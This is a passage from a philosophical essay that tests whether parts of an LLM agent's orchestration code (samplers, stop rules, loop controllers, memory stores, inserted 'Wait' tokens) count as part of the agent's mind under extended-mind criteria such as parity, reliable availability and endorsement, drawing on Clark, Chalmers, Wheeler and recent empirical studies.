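Line 6 is closer to the restaurants. The scores weight the draw, so "edit" comes up most often and "finish" least often, whereas a faulty memory chip that changed "edit" to "run" would do so whatever the scores were. The weighting can therefore pass the test as a way of choosing that usually takes the best-supported option. Psychologists often model human choice with the same formula, using the temperature to measure how consistently a person takes the better option. This shows how naturally people describe the function as choosing when they find it in a person, though it doesn't show that brains draw random numbers. Top-p trimming can also pass, because ruling out weak options is a familiar part of making a decision.

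The case for counting the number 0.80 as part of the agent's mind is weaker. Imagine a Martian with a gland that supplies random numbers to the part of his brain that makes decisions. Some people would call the gland part of how he thinks, while others would compare it to a coin he keeps in his pocket. Because people would hesitate over the gland, the parity principle doesn't settle whether the random number generator is part of the agent's mind.

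This result is a little awkward for anyone who wants to count line 6 as part of the agent's mind. Greedy choice is the easiest form of sampling to recognise as cognitive, but it adds nothing to what the scores already determine. When sampling does change the agent's action, for example from editing the file to running the test again, the change comes from the random number.

### Three ways to stop

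The agent already has an end token, which line 8 detects, and a limit of 2,000 tokens in line 9. A third rule could stop the run once there is enough evidence. For example, if the shop's test is unreliable and lets faulty code pass half the time, the programmer could add a line that ends the run when the test has passed three times in a row.

The network learned when to score the end token highly, so any judgement that the text is complete is already in line 5 and needs no argument from parity. Line 8 only detects the token and leaves the loop. If the network did this itself, it would stop generating text after producing the token, as a speaker stops at the end of a sentence. Most of us would probably say that this step carries out a decision to stop, much as the nerves to the speaker's mouth do, and would hesitate to call it part of making the decision.

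**The token limit.** A network that had learned to count its own tokens and stop at 2,000, even halfway through an edit, would be like a friend who stopped talking at the 2,000th word of every speech, even mid-sentence. We would suspect that the friend had a neurological fault. Her silence would interrupt her thinking, as fainting does. So line 9, which sets the token limit, fails the parity test.

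Some limits affect thinking because the thinker knows about them. Someone who gives herself ten minutes for a crossword may skip the hard clues and start guessing near the end. The network can't adjust in this way under line 9, because the count never enters the context. A loop controller could write the number of remaining tokens into the context, and a network might then behave more like the crossword solver. In that case the network's use of the number would pass the test, but the cut-off itself would be no more cognitive than before.

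The evidence rule makes a false success less likely, because faulty code has a one in two chance of passing a single run of the unreliable test but only a one in eight chance of passing any given three runs. If the network itself had kept track of the passes and stopped after enough of them, few people would hesitate to call this weighing evidence, so the rule satisfies the parity principle. Psychologists describe many quick human decisions in the same way, as evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold.

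A similar point applies to Gemini CLI's rule of aborting after five identical tool requests. If someone tries the same key in the same lock five times, notices the repetition and gives up, they have surely been thinking.

These results don't match the earlier distinction between stops that start with the network and stops imposed on it. The end token starts with the network, but line 8 has only a doubtful claim to be cognitive. The evidence rule has a much better claim because it depends on how the task is going, even though it can end a run without any signal from the network.

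### Deciding to continue and being run again

Suppose Inga reaches the museum and finds the door locked. She considers going home, then decides to look for a side entrance. Meanwhile her brainstem keeps her awake. She couldn't decide anything without it, but it would keep her awake whether the door was locked or not.

Line 2 resembles the brainstem. It starts another turn whatever happened in the last one, until something stops the run or it has gone twenty turns. Insofar as the agent decides to continue, it does so in lines 5 and 6, which produce a reply that begins with "run" or "edit" instead of "finish". If we moved line 2 into the network as a connection from the last layer back to the first, it would still only keep the process going, so by the parity test, being run again is a condition for thinking rather than part of it.

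Other loop controllers do more. Hermes, for example, doesn't finish while changes to the code are still unchecked. We would call this double-checking if a person did it, so it would pass the parity test. But the same loop also contains code that fails, so a loop controller can't pass or fail as a whole.

Lines 10 and 13 also fit the parity principle better than line 2, because they build up the context, which is the network's record of earlier turns. If the network kept such a record in its own layers, we would readily call it memory. Clark concedes that Otto's notebook by itself is no more a cognitive system than a single neuron is, and argues that it counts because of its role in the rest of Otto's thinking. The same reasoning applies to these lines, though it may seem odd to compare a notebook to code that only appends text to a list.

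Keith Butler, another critic of the extended mind, argued that the brain always ultimately determines what a person does, and that outside things are not cognitive because they never do. In an AI agent, the code ultimately determines what happens. However high a score the network gives "finish", Hermes can still run the network again. By Butler's criterion, the controller would be a better candidate for the mind than the network.

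Clark's reply to Butler suggests that we shouldn't accept this criterion either. Clark applies it inside the head: if only the frontal lobes had the final say, the rest of the brain wouldn't count as part of the mind, and neither would anything the person remembers. So a process can be cognitive without having the final say. Nor is having the final say enough to make a process cognitive, since the token limit has the final say over the length of a reply and isn't cognitive by the parity test.

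### How much detail should the test keep?

All these verdicts depend on how we describe the function before we move it. This problem comes from functionalism, the theory that a state is mental because of its role in a larger system, whatever the state is made of. We can describe a role coarsely, as "stores information for later", or in fine detail, down to how quickly the information fades. Philosophers call this level of detail the grain of the description.

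Robert Rupert argued in 2004 for a fine grain. His argument, as Wheeler sets it out, relies on memory experiments. People remember a pair of words, such as "dog" and "kettle", better if they make up their own story linking the two, which is called the generation effect. Notebooks don't show it, because an entry is equally easy to read whether the reader or an experimenter thought of the story. Rupert also points to interference, in which old pairs make new ones harder to learn. He concludes that notebooks and human memory differ too much to count as the same kind of thing. His argument would also exclude lines 10 and 13, because they store every message equally well, whoever wrote it.

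Wheeler answers with an imaginary patient. Her memory is entirely in her head and brings up the right information at the right time, but it lacks the generation effect. Psychologists would be eager to study her, and Wheeler can't imagine any of them concluding that she has no memory. The generation effect is therefore a feature of human memory, not a requirement for memory in general.

Rupert also objects that a notion of memory broad enough for both people and notebooks would be too thin to explain anything. Wheeler thinks the patient answers this too, because psychologists would investigate her as an unusual case of memory, so the broad notion already guides their work. Mark Rowlands, whose work defends extended cognition, had warned of a stalemate in which Rupert takes a fine grain for granted and Wheeler a coarse one. The patient helps to break it, but she lacks only one detail, so we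 can't tell from her case how many more could go before we stopped calling what was left a memory.

Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that functionalism counts far too much as part of the mind. Most of us accept that Martians could have minds even if their pains faded more slowly than ours and they learned at different speeds, so functionalism must be coarse enough to include them. Suppose someone owns a desktop computer with a program that can work out dates in the Mayan calendar for the next 5,000 years, but never runs it. If a Martian had the same unused program in his head, we would count it as part of his mind. By parity, the desktop program is then part of its owner's mind. In two more of Sprevak's examples, which Akagi mentions, everyone in a library would believe the contents of the books, and anyone with a graphing calculator would know integral calculus. Sprevak considers these results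 absurd and concludes that functionalism is false.

By the same reasoning, an unused calendar program on the test-repair agent's computer would already be part of the agent's cognition, because the agent could start it at any time with "run".

Several philosophers have tried to block the argument:

- Wheeler objects to the step with the Martian. If the program wasn't cognitive on the desk, it can't become cognitive merely by moving into a Martian's head.
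- *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* argues that the grain need not be coarse at all. We can define human belief by its links to human consciousness and judgement, and allow Martians their own set of linked states. A human notebook may have the right links to neither.
- Akagi thinks Sprevak runs together two claims, that cognitive processing extends and that mental states such as beliefs do. The distinction matters for code, since line 6 could be part of the processing without being a belief.
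- Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, also criticises Sprevak's argument, but gives Clark little comfort. He holds that the common-sense functionalism Clark relies on doesn't imply an extended mind in the first place.

Wheeler admits in a footnote that his reply has a weakness, because the order in which we consider the cases affects the verdict. If we start with the desktop program, it looks like a tool, even when we then imagine it in the Martian's head, but if we start with the Martian, his inner program looks like part of his mind. The order can also affect how we judge line 6. It looks like a small utility if we start from "pick(scores, temperature, top_p)", but like a thought if we start from a network settling on its next word.

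### One stop condition at three grains

Whether the evidence rule and the token limit count as alike depends on the grain of description. The same description fits both at a coarse grain and at a fine grain, but not at an intermediate grain.

| Grain | Description | Three passes in a row | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Ends deliberation when done | Counts as cognitive | Counts, if "done" includes running out of room |
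| Middle | Ends deliberation when the evidence is strong enough | Counts as cognitive | Description doesn't fit |
| Fine | Compares an integer with a limit | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Changing the level of description reverses both earlier results, even though the code stays the same. The token limit now passes the parity test under the coarse description, and the evidence rule now fails it under the fine one.

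Clark prefers a coarse-grained standard. For beliefs, he asks only that the stored information be trusted and that it guide reasoning and behaviour in roughly the usual ways, meaning that the thinker could join a human community without causing constant misunderstandings. This helps with Otto, but it's hard to apply to a stop condition, which is not a belief and is not used to communicate.

The fine-grained description has a different fault, in that with enough detail the brain fails the parity test along with the code. Many neurons fire when their combined input passes a threshold, and nobody would recognise thinking in that description either.

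The details can still matter. Wheeler argues that anything cognitive plausibly needs to generalise flexibly and cope with damaged or unclear input, and that these abilities may depend on how a system works at a fine grain. The evidence rule lacks this flexibility. If its code looks for the word "passed" and an update makes the test software print "ok" instead, the count stays at zero and the rule never stops the run. A network that read "ok" would very likely treat it as a pass. But Wheeler's requirement is for whole cognitive systems, and it would be too strict to impose it on every part, since a single neuron doesn't meet it either.

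The middle description seems best because it tells us the most about why the run ended when it did. The run continued after two passes because two were weaker evidence than three. The token limit has no such explanation, since it would have stopped a good reply and a bad one at the same point. This supports counting the evidence rule and excluding the limit. But this reason comes from outside the parity principle, and someone who prefers another grain of description can apply the principle just as correctly and reach a different verdict.

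### Difference instead of likeness

Some defenders of extended cognition put less weight on parity, or give it up. John Sutton and Richard Menary think the differences between inner and outer parts matter more than the similarities. Sutton, quoted by Wheeler, says the outer parts "need not mimic or replicate the formats, dynamics, or functions" of the inner ones. They can contribute by doing what the inner ones can't, an idea known as complementarity. Menary emphasises how the parts come together when people learn to handle external symbols skilfully and according to rules, which changes what they can do.

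Orchestration code fits this idea better than it fits parity. The network scores tokens and line 6 picks one, and neither can do the other's job. Training has also prepared the network for the code, since giving the end token a high score would be pointless without something like line 8 to detect it. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this kind of fit with a fish, which swims so efficiently partly because it has evolved to exploit swirls and eddies in the water, including some it makes with its own tail. The network does something similar when it continues a reply, since its input includes tokens that came from its own earlier scores.

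But Wheeler doesn't think complementarity can show that the outer parts are cognitive. A critic can accept all these differences and still say that the network thinks and the code only helps. The more the two differ, the easier this is to say. Clark once proposed combining complementarity with parity, so that inner and outer parts differ in their detailed computations but are alike in storing and transforming information. Wheeler agrees that both can be true at once, but denies that together they prove the outer parts are cognitive.

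He argues from the default position that we should place thinking inside the head until we have strong reasons not to, because cognitive science has had so much success on that assumption. This is less persuasive for AI agents, because that success came from studying people and gives us little reason to assume that an agent's thinking is all in its network. Without the default, the burden of proof is shared more evenly, but complementarity still provides no positive reason to count the code as part of the agent's mind.

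An example Wheeler takes from William Bechtel shows the difficulty. Bechtel explains some human reasoning, such as logical deduction, by a neural network that recognises patterns and written symbols outside the network. He seems to think that only the network is cognitive. Wheeler points out that if this sort of reasoning is cognitive because it follows rules to combine symbols, then the network and the written symbols together are cognitive. Bechtel and Wheeler agree about what each part does and how the parts complement each other, but this doesn't settle who is right.

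## Reliable availability

The parity principle sets no minimum duration for a process. Under Clark's "for that time" wording, a calculator that Inga borrows for one sum is part of her thinking until she returns it. A standing belief needs a more lasting resource. Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to say that Otto already believed the museum's address if he had looked it up in a book he used only once, so they list the features that make his notebook a better candidate.

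Two of these features make up the condition of reliable availability. Clark and Chalmers write that the notebook is "a constant in Otto's life", meaning that when its contents would be relevant, "he will rarely take action without consulting it". They add that those contents are "directly available without difficulty". In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark asks that a resource be "reliably available and typically invoked". Otto, for example, won't say that he doesn't know something until he has checked his notebook. Clark also asks that the resource's information be "easily accessible as and when required".

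A resource can meet this condition without being available at every moment. Otto showers without his notebook and can't read it in the dark, but Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep either. For Clark and Chalmers, the information has to be easily available when the person needs it. They add in a footnote that constancy might depend on Otto's history with the notebook, or only on his dispositions, meaning what he would do if the need arose. Their wording fits the second reading, which will matter for a turn limit that never takes effect.

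### Present, within reach and in use

The condition requires that the resource is there, that the subject can consult it, and that the subject regularly does. A resource can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. An encyclopedia that its owner never opens meets only the first two. A pacemaker is there and works at every heartbeat, but its wearer can't consult it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* shortens the whole condition to a notebook that is "reliably consulted", which emphasizes only use.

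AI agents, too, can leave an available resource unused. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 recorded runs in which agents with one of three memory systems tried to fix software bugs. The systems put stored notes into the network's context, and an AI judge assessed whether each note had influenced the agent's later actions. Most notes were irrelevant to the task. Of the relevant ones, 51 to 80 per cent went unused, depending on the system. These figures rest on the judge's assessment of the recorded runs, since Xu and colleagues did not remove individual notes and run the tasks again.

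If the network is the subject, the parts of the orchestration code meet different requirements:

| Part | Present | Within the network's reach | In regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling code | At every token | Its results are, its settings aren't | Runs at every token |
| Turn limit | Throughout the run | Only if the controller writes it into the context | Checked every turn, but may never take effect |
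| Loop controller | In every run, though not always the same one | Only what it writes into the context | Runs on every turn |

### Sampling code and the temperature it hides

Line 6 is more constant than Otto's notebook, because the agent can't produce a token without it. But the network can't look up the temperature the way Otto looks up an address. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model can only infer this setting from its own output. When they set the temperature of Gemini Pro 1.0 to 0.5 and asked whether it was high or low, the model correctly answered that it was low, citing the consistency of its recent replies. They count a correct inference of this kind as a minimal form of introspection.

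Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a patient who learns he has a fever because someone shows him the thermometer. They tested four other models at temperatures from 0 to 2. Models asked to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, even when it was low, and models asked to write a factual one nearly always reported a low temperature. In a second test, the models guessed their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than a different model that saw the same text. The tests were done in June 2025, and newer models might guess better, but they would still be guessing from the text.

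This counts against the sampling code if the code has to resemble a notebook. But Inga can't inspect how her memory works either, only what it delivers. The network gets line 6's output without any search, because the chosen token is in its next input. So the sampling code is available to the network as a process, though not as a store of information.

The condition applies to processes. Clark says that general availability, rather than the skull, is the most important difference between the Tetris button and the neural implant, since the button works only at the console, while the implant goes wherever the player goes. Line 6 is closer to the implant because a programmer can't generate text with the network without it, though they can run the network without it for other purposes, such as scoring an existing text.

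Clark's phrase "typically invoked" leaves open who does the invoking. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas the inner loop runs line 6. The sampling code fails this requirement if the subject has to start the process, but it clearly passes if the subject's activity only has to run through the process regularly.

A network can also control its own sampling settings. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) describes AutoDeco, which adds two small components to a network. At each token, they use the network's internal state to predict a temperature and a top-p cut-off, which the model applies to its own probabilities. At the start of turn 3, such a network might predict a low temperature because "edit" was clearly right. AutoDeco moves the settings inside the network, leaving only the random draw outside, rather than making an outside resource easier to reach.

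### A limit that never takes effect

The test-repair agent finishes in five turns, so its cap of 20 never stops it. Agents commonly finish before reaching their caps. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro a cap of 100 web searches per question. It used about 14 on average, and only 0.8 per cent of the questions needed more than 50.

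The same kind of rule can take effect much more often when the limit is lower. Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026), in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, tested an agent that answers questions about a fictional factory by searching its records. A cap of 10 tool calls cut the agent off on 62 of 148 questions, while a cap of 30 cut it off on 3.

If the cap of 10 is reliably available, the cap of 30 should be too. Suppose Otto's notebook contains a locksmith's number, and he never locks himself out. The number is still available to him, because he would look it up if he were locked out. Clark and Chalmers ask only that he consult the notebook when its contents are relevant. A turn limit becomes relevant when the turns run out, and line 2 always applies it then. So on the dispositional reading, a limit can meet the requirement of regular use even if it never stops a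 run.

The network cannot see the count that line 2 keeps. Liu and colleagues added a tracker that writes the calls used and the calls remaining into the context after each tool result. With the cap still at 100, accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, rose from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent, averaged over three runs. With a cap of 10, it was 12.8 per cent with the tracker and 10.3 without. These gains are small, and the count may not explain all of the improvement, because the tracker's first message also includes advice on how to spend the budget. Still, the network seems to use the count when it can see it. The tracker makes the count available to the network much as Otto's notebook makes the address available to him, but the network has no more access than before to the code that enforces the cap.

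### This controller, or any controller

An agent can't run without a loop controller, but the same network may run under different controllers at different times. It may also run under several at once, since many companies build agents on the same model.

Clark and Chalmers discuss a similar worry about people, that real thinking uses only what a person can bring to any situation. This would exclude pocket calculators and other things that come and go. They are sympathetic, but reply that the worry shows only that the coupling must be reliable. A calculator that is always there when its owner needs it is part of her basic equipment, and its occasional loss doesn't matter, since brains suffer losses too.

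This reply covers a resource that is sometimes missing, but not one that somebody replaces with another. Otto would surely keep his beliefs if he copied every entry into a new notebook, so the condition must require the same information rather than the same paper. For a process such as rotating a shape, any console with a working button would do. By analogy, the network needs code that does the same job, but it doesn't have to be this particular code.

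How much reliable availability requires depends on how we describe the controller's job. Every agent has code that calls the network again, so a controller in that broad sense is always available. Code that rejects a "finish" when the changes are unchecked is available under Hermes, but not in the fourteen-line agent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to extend the network's mind into its controller, because the loop that every agent has failed the parity test, while the double-checking that passed depends on the harness. The best candidate is the code that builds up the context, because every agent needs some version of it and it resembles memory.

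Benchmark results suggest that some networks depend on a particular harness more than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks across several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 0.923 with the Claude Code harness and 0.698 with Codex. The rate for another model, GLM-5.1, hardly changed between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a larger gap on a set of software bugs, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent with one harness and 34 per cent with another. It also says that public data can't show which components cause such gaps. Prompts and tools also differ between harnesses, so the orchestration code may account for only part of the gaps.

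Some of the variation is also due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares changing the harness with running the same one again. On one set of hard tasks, each changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median. Some combinations of model and harness made a real difference, but a harness that helped one model could worsen another's results.

For GLM-5.1, then, "some code of its kind" looks like the right reading. For Claude Opus 4.8, the kind would have to be narrower, and the network would often lack it. This is less of a problem if the subject is one run of the whole system, because the controller that starts a run normally stays until it ends.

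### Availability as a time budget

In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) quantify the condition. They study agents with a separate memory store that a program searches by meaning, as Digital Andy's app did. Such stores are often on a remote server, and agents typically query them at most once per turn. They ask what would change if the agent could query the store at every reasoning step, meaning every call to the network.

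They read constancy and direct availability as a limit on delay. Suppose an agent spends $r$ seconds reasoning at each step and makes $f$ lookups that take $c$ seconds each. The step then lasts $r + fc$ seconds, of which $fc$ goes on memory. If memory may take up at most a share $\beta$ of the total time, the most lookups the agent can afford per step is:

$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

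With $\beta = 0.1$ and $r = 1$ second, memory may add about 111 milliseconds to each step. Lookup time includes both the time a program called an embedder takes to convert the query into numbers and the time needed to search the store.

| Where the parts run | Time per lookup ($c$) | Lookups per step |
|---|---|---|
| Store and embedder in the agent's own process | about 117 microseconds | about 953 |
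| Store in the process, embedder over a network | about 202 milliseconds | 0.55 |
| Both over a network | about 312 milliseconds | 0.36 |

Below 1, the agent can't make even one lookup at every step. At 0.55, it can make roughly one every two steps. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that a fast enough store is eligible to be part of the agent's working memory, the small amount of information that a thinker keeps ready for immediate use. The store becomes part of working memory when the loop consults it.

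Clark and Chalmers describe a case that counts against equating availability with speed. Inga's friend Lucy has the museum's address in her head, but only a narrow connection links that memory to the rest of her thinking, so she recalls it less efficiently. They hold that she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street, and would hesitate only if she had to struggle to retrieve the address or needed a psychotherapist's help. Clark likewise sees no reason to deny beliefs to an alien whose recall is slightly slower than ours.

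Khan and Lipizzi have a partial answer, because their claim is about working memory and Lucy has a standing belief. Looking something up in a notebook takes seconds, so by their formula Otto's notebook is long-term memory. They accept that a store with a delay of 110 milliseconds could be working memory for a slower thinker. On this account, speed determines what kind of memory a store is. But they also make the stronger claim that delay decides whether a store is memory the agent "has" or a database it connects to, and Lucy's case is a good reason to doubt that.

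The cut-off also depends on $\beta$, which the designer chooses. If memory may take up a fifth of the time instead of a tenth, the set-up with a delay of 202 milliseconds allows 1.24 lookups per step and no longer needs to ration them. Changing $\beta$ can therefore move a store across the cut-off, though, as Khan and Lipizzi note, it never changes the stores' ranking.

### The loop guard

In their main experiment, Khan and Lipizzi varied only the speed of the store. An agent worked through 24 security alerts over four turns, deciding whether to investigate or skip each one. Half the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones. The network saw only the last four exchanges, so it no longer had access to older alerts. Whenever the network chose to investigate, code called a loop guard could first search the store for the same incident and block a repeat.

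The guard had 100 milliseconds per turn for lookups. If the next lookup would have exceeded that limit, the investigation went ahead unchecked. The experimenters ran two OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, on five sets of alerts at each delay. The table gives the average number of redundant investigations, out of 12 duplicates.

| Added delay per lookup | Lookups that fitted | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini |
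|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The models recognised about five of the twelve duplicates unaided, and the guard caught the other seven when there was time for its check to run. For each model, an exact permutation test comparing no delay with a 110-millisecond delay gave *p* = 0.0079, the lowest value possible with five sets per condition. In a scripted version with no language model, redundant actions rose from 0 to 10 out of 10. Khan and Lipizzi present that version to demonstrate the arithmetic, not as evidence.

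The delay never changed what a lookup returned, and it did harm only because a rule skipped checks when time ran out. Without that rule, 19 lookups at 110 milliseconds would have added about two seconds to the run, and the guard would have caught the same duplicates. Khan and Lipizzi therefore limit their claim to agents with a fixed time budget. With GPT-5 nano and a delay of 110 milliseconds, even a budget of 500 milliseconds per turn left 1.6 redundant investigations.

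A simpler method did almost as well as the fast guard. When the program copied the store's contents into the context once at the start of each turn, the averages were 0.6 and 0.4, which were indistinguishable in the test from those at zero delay. The only duplicates this method can miss are those that arise within a turn, so checking at every step should matter more in agents that take many steps per turn.

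### The recall task and the silent filter

The second experiment tested whether an agent would use a store that was always available. In a six-turn conversation about a trip, a user stated five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, and at the end asked the agent to list them. The network could see only the last four messages. Khan and Lipizzi ran four models from the GPT-5 family five times under each of five conditions, for a total of 100 runs.

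| Condition | Average requirements recalled, by model |
|---|---|
| No help | 0 of 5 |
| Model told that earlier messages disappear | 0 of 5 |
| Model told to restate every requirement in each reply | 5 of 5 |
| Tools for saving to and searching a store | 3.6 to 4.8 |
| The same tools with a duplicate filter | 4.8 to 5.0 |

The store kept everything the agents saved and returned results in a fraction of a millisecond. But the agents searched it only once per run, when the user asked for the list, and a search returned at most eight entries. The agents had often saved the same requirement several times in different words, so duplicates pushed other requirements out of the results.

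The filter compared each new entry with the closest existing one and discarded it if the two were too similar. The tool still returned "saved", so the network had no sign that the entry had been discarded. The experimenters had set the similarity threshold beforehand, using logs from the unfiltered runs. In 20 new runs, the filter blocked 109 duplicates without rejecting any new requirements, and 18 of the runs scored 5 out of 5.

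Restating everything still did slightly better on this small task, but its cost grows as the conversation gets longer. In a 25-turn version, it cost 1.23 to 1.58 times as much as running the agent with no help, while the filtered store cost 1.00 to 1.26 times as much.

Khan and Lipizzi conclude from the two experiments that low delay makes a resource available, while the wiring of the loop leads the agent to consult and endorse it. Whether wiring can provide endorsement is a question for the next condition. They note that the clause about Otto rarely acting without his notebook belongs with the wiring, since no store can make an agent consult it. They therefore don't claim that the trip store was part of the agent's working memory. They make that claim only for the guard, which checked before every investigation. They also don't claim that speed could show that a resource is part of thinking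 rather than an aid to it.

They list several limits. They tested only two kinds of task, the main results used one window size for each, and the network delays were added artificially. A keyword check graded the recall answers, and the language model that confirmed the grades came from the same company as the models tested. When they repeated the recall experiment, GPT-5 nano did worse with the filter than it had the first time, because in some runs it saved facts but never searched for them. Khan also developed the store used in the tests, as the paper discloses.

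### From a memory store to control code

In the guard experiment, only the guard searched the store, and it did so after the network had chosen to investigate. The store's speed therefore made it available to the loop controller. This fits Khan and Lipizzi's description of memory as something the agent has, if the agent is the whole running system. But then the guard is already part of the subject, so the availability condition doesn't apply to it. If the subject is the network, it can't reach the guard's store, just as it can't reach the temperature.

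Line 6 and the duplicate filter run every time, though the network doesn't have to call them and can't detect what they do. Otto uses his notebook regularly out of habit, and he could break that habit. Guaranteed use is more like Inga's use of her memory, because she doesn't usually decide to consult it and the address simply comes to her. So the sampling code doesn't fail the requirement of regular use just because a programmer wired it in.

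The result about speed carries over only in part. A slow store did harm because the program could skip a lookup. It can't skip line 6, so if picking a token took 110 milliseconds, the agent would produce the same tokens more slowly. The formula therefore doesn't apply to the sampling code or to the lines that build up the context.

It does apply to checks that a loop controller can leave out. Gemini CLI uses a language model to check whether the agent is stuck, but only after thirty turns on a prompt. If such a check took one second, as long as a reasoning step, and checks were limited to a tenth of the total time, there could be one check every nine steps. By Khan and Lipizzi's standard, the check would be something the agent consults occasionally, even though recognising that one is stuck is easier to call thinking than anything line 6 does.

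## Automatic endorsement

Someone can consult a resource every day without trusting it. If Otto always consulted his notebook but then phoned the museum to confirm the address, the notebook would be reliably available, but he would be treating it more like a tip from a stranger than a memory. Clark and Chalmers therefore include a third feature of Otto's case, that when he retrieves information from the notebook "he automatically endorses it", meaning that he accepts it and acts on it without checking it first.

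Trust comes in degrees. Clark and Chalmers expect most people's use of the internet to fail their criteria, partly because people don't trust it enough. But they think one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could store some of the other's beliefs, if there is a high degree of trust.

### Past endorsement

The fourth feature of Otto's case is that he consciously endorsed the address in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did. Clark and Chalmers doubt that belief requires this. People may acquire beliefs without consciously endorsing them, through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If a surgeon gave Inga a false memory that the museum was on 51st Street and she walked there, it would be natural to say that she believed it. Clark and Chalmers also ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but leave the question open.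 They allow history to matter, provided that belief depends mainly on features of the present.

Without the fourth condition, a forged entry that Otto trusts would qualify as his belief just as much as one he wrote himself. The same issue arises for AI agents, because code can insert words into a reply without any contribution from the network's scores.

Ordinary tokens have something like past endorsement, in varying degrees. Greedy choice adds "edit" to the reply because the network scored it highest. A draw of 0.95 at temperature 1 adds "finish", although the network scored it lowest of the three. When the code inserts a word directly, the scores play no part. Training that rewards a model for text it generated with the sampler running might also be analogous to past endorsement, though the endorsement would apply to habits rather than particular words.

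### Code that asserts nothing

Otto can trust or doubt his notebook because its entries can be true or false. Most orchestration code just does something. When line 14 ends a run that has cost too much, it makes no claim that anyone could accept or reject. Other parts of the code do deliver content to the network:

| Output | Can it be true or false? | What endorsing it would involve |
|---|---|---|
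| The token "edit" | Not alone, though it can form part of a claim | Carrying on in line with it |
| A message that the test failed | Yes | Looking for the fault |
| A reply that a note was "saved" | Yes | Relying on the note being there |
| A summary that replaces earlier turns | Yes | Continuing from it as a record of the work |
| An exit from the loop | No | Nothing, since the network receives no further input |

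The summary is the closest to Otto's notebook. Some loop controllers save space by replacing old turns with a short summary, which may then be the network's only record of them. If the summary wrongly lists the plus sign as fixed, the network may well carry on as if it were. It can still discover the mistake by running the test again, but it can't check the summary against the original turns.

It would be a stretch to say that a network endorses a loop exit, since a lamp would endorse its switch in the same sense. The endorsement criterion therefore doesn't apply to exits, so they neither meet nor fail it. Clark and Chalmers list endorsement among the features that make Otto's notebook entry a belief, but they count the rotation on the Tetris screen as thinking without asking whether the player endorses the button. The lack of anything to endorse therefore shouldn't exclude a stop condition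 from an agent's thinking, but the criterion can't help to include it either.

### No means to refuse

Once line 7 has added a token to the reply, the next call to the network takes that token as input, and the network can't reject or delete it. This acceptance is automatic, but it is closer to having someone else move your hand than to endorsement. Otto's trust is automatic too, but he could withdraw it. If he noticed an entry in unfamiliar handwriting, he might stop and check it.

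The network can do something similar, but only afterwards. If an unlucky draw selects "run" on turn 3, the network can still give "edit" a high score on turn 4. It can also follow a false sentence with a correction. The network always continues from the token it gets, so only the content of the continuation can be evidence of endorsement. After "finish" there is no such evidence, because the run is over.

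### Inserting "Wait"

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they end the working with a special marker. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on 1,000 worked examples and controlled the length of its working with a method they call budget forcing. Code shortens the working by inserting the end marker, after which the model answers. It lengthens the working by blocking the marker and adding "Wait" to the text.

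In the paper's illustration, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. The code adds "Wait", and the model rereads the question and counts three. It then attributes its first answer to a quick reading of the word, without mentioning the intervention.

Budget forcing raised the model's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of two problems. The gains flattened after the code had stopped the model from ending its reasoning six times, and doing this too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different insertions, preventing the ending twice with each. The other two tests were MATH500, with 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 science questions at PhD level.

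| Intervention | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Ending prevented, no word added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" added | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" added | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" added | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The gains from "Wait" amount to one problem on AIME24 and four questions on GPQA Diamond, so they are weak evidence that it is the best word. In the second row, keeping the model going without adding a word never helped, and the model solved 14 fewer problems on MATH500. The inserted word therefore seems to have helped beyond giving the model extra time.

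Later work has used the same method with mixed results. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a special token whose internal representation was learned. The learned token did better than "Wait" where "Wait" already helped, but brought no statistically significant improvement where "Wait" brought none. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) includes a version in which code keeps adding "Wait" until the working reaches an exact number of tokens, and only then allows the end marker. Before that point, the working continues however highly the network scores the marker.

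These experiments show that an inserted word influences the network, but not that the network endorses it. "Wait" makes no claim that could be accepted or rejected. In the raspberry example, the model withdrew its own count of two. Muennighoff and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't ask the model whether it had meant to write "Wait", so their results aren't evidence that the model disowns the word either.

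### "Did you mean to say that?"

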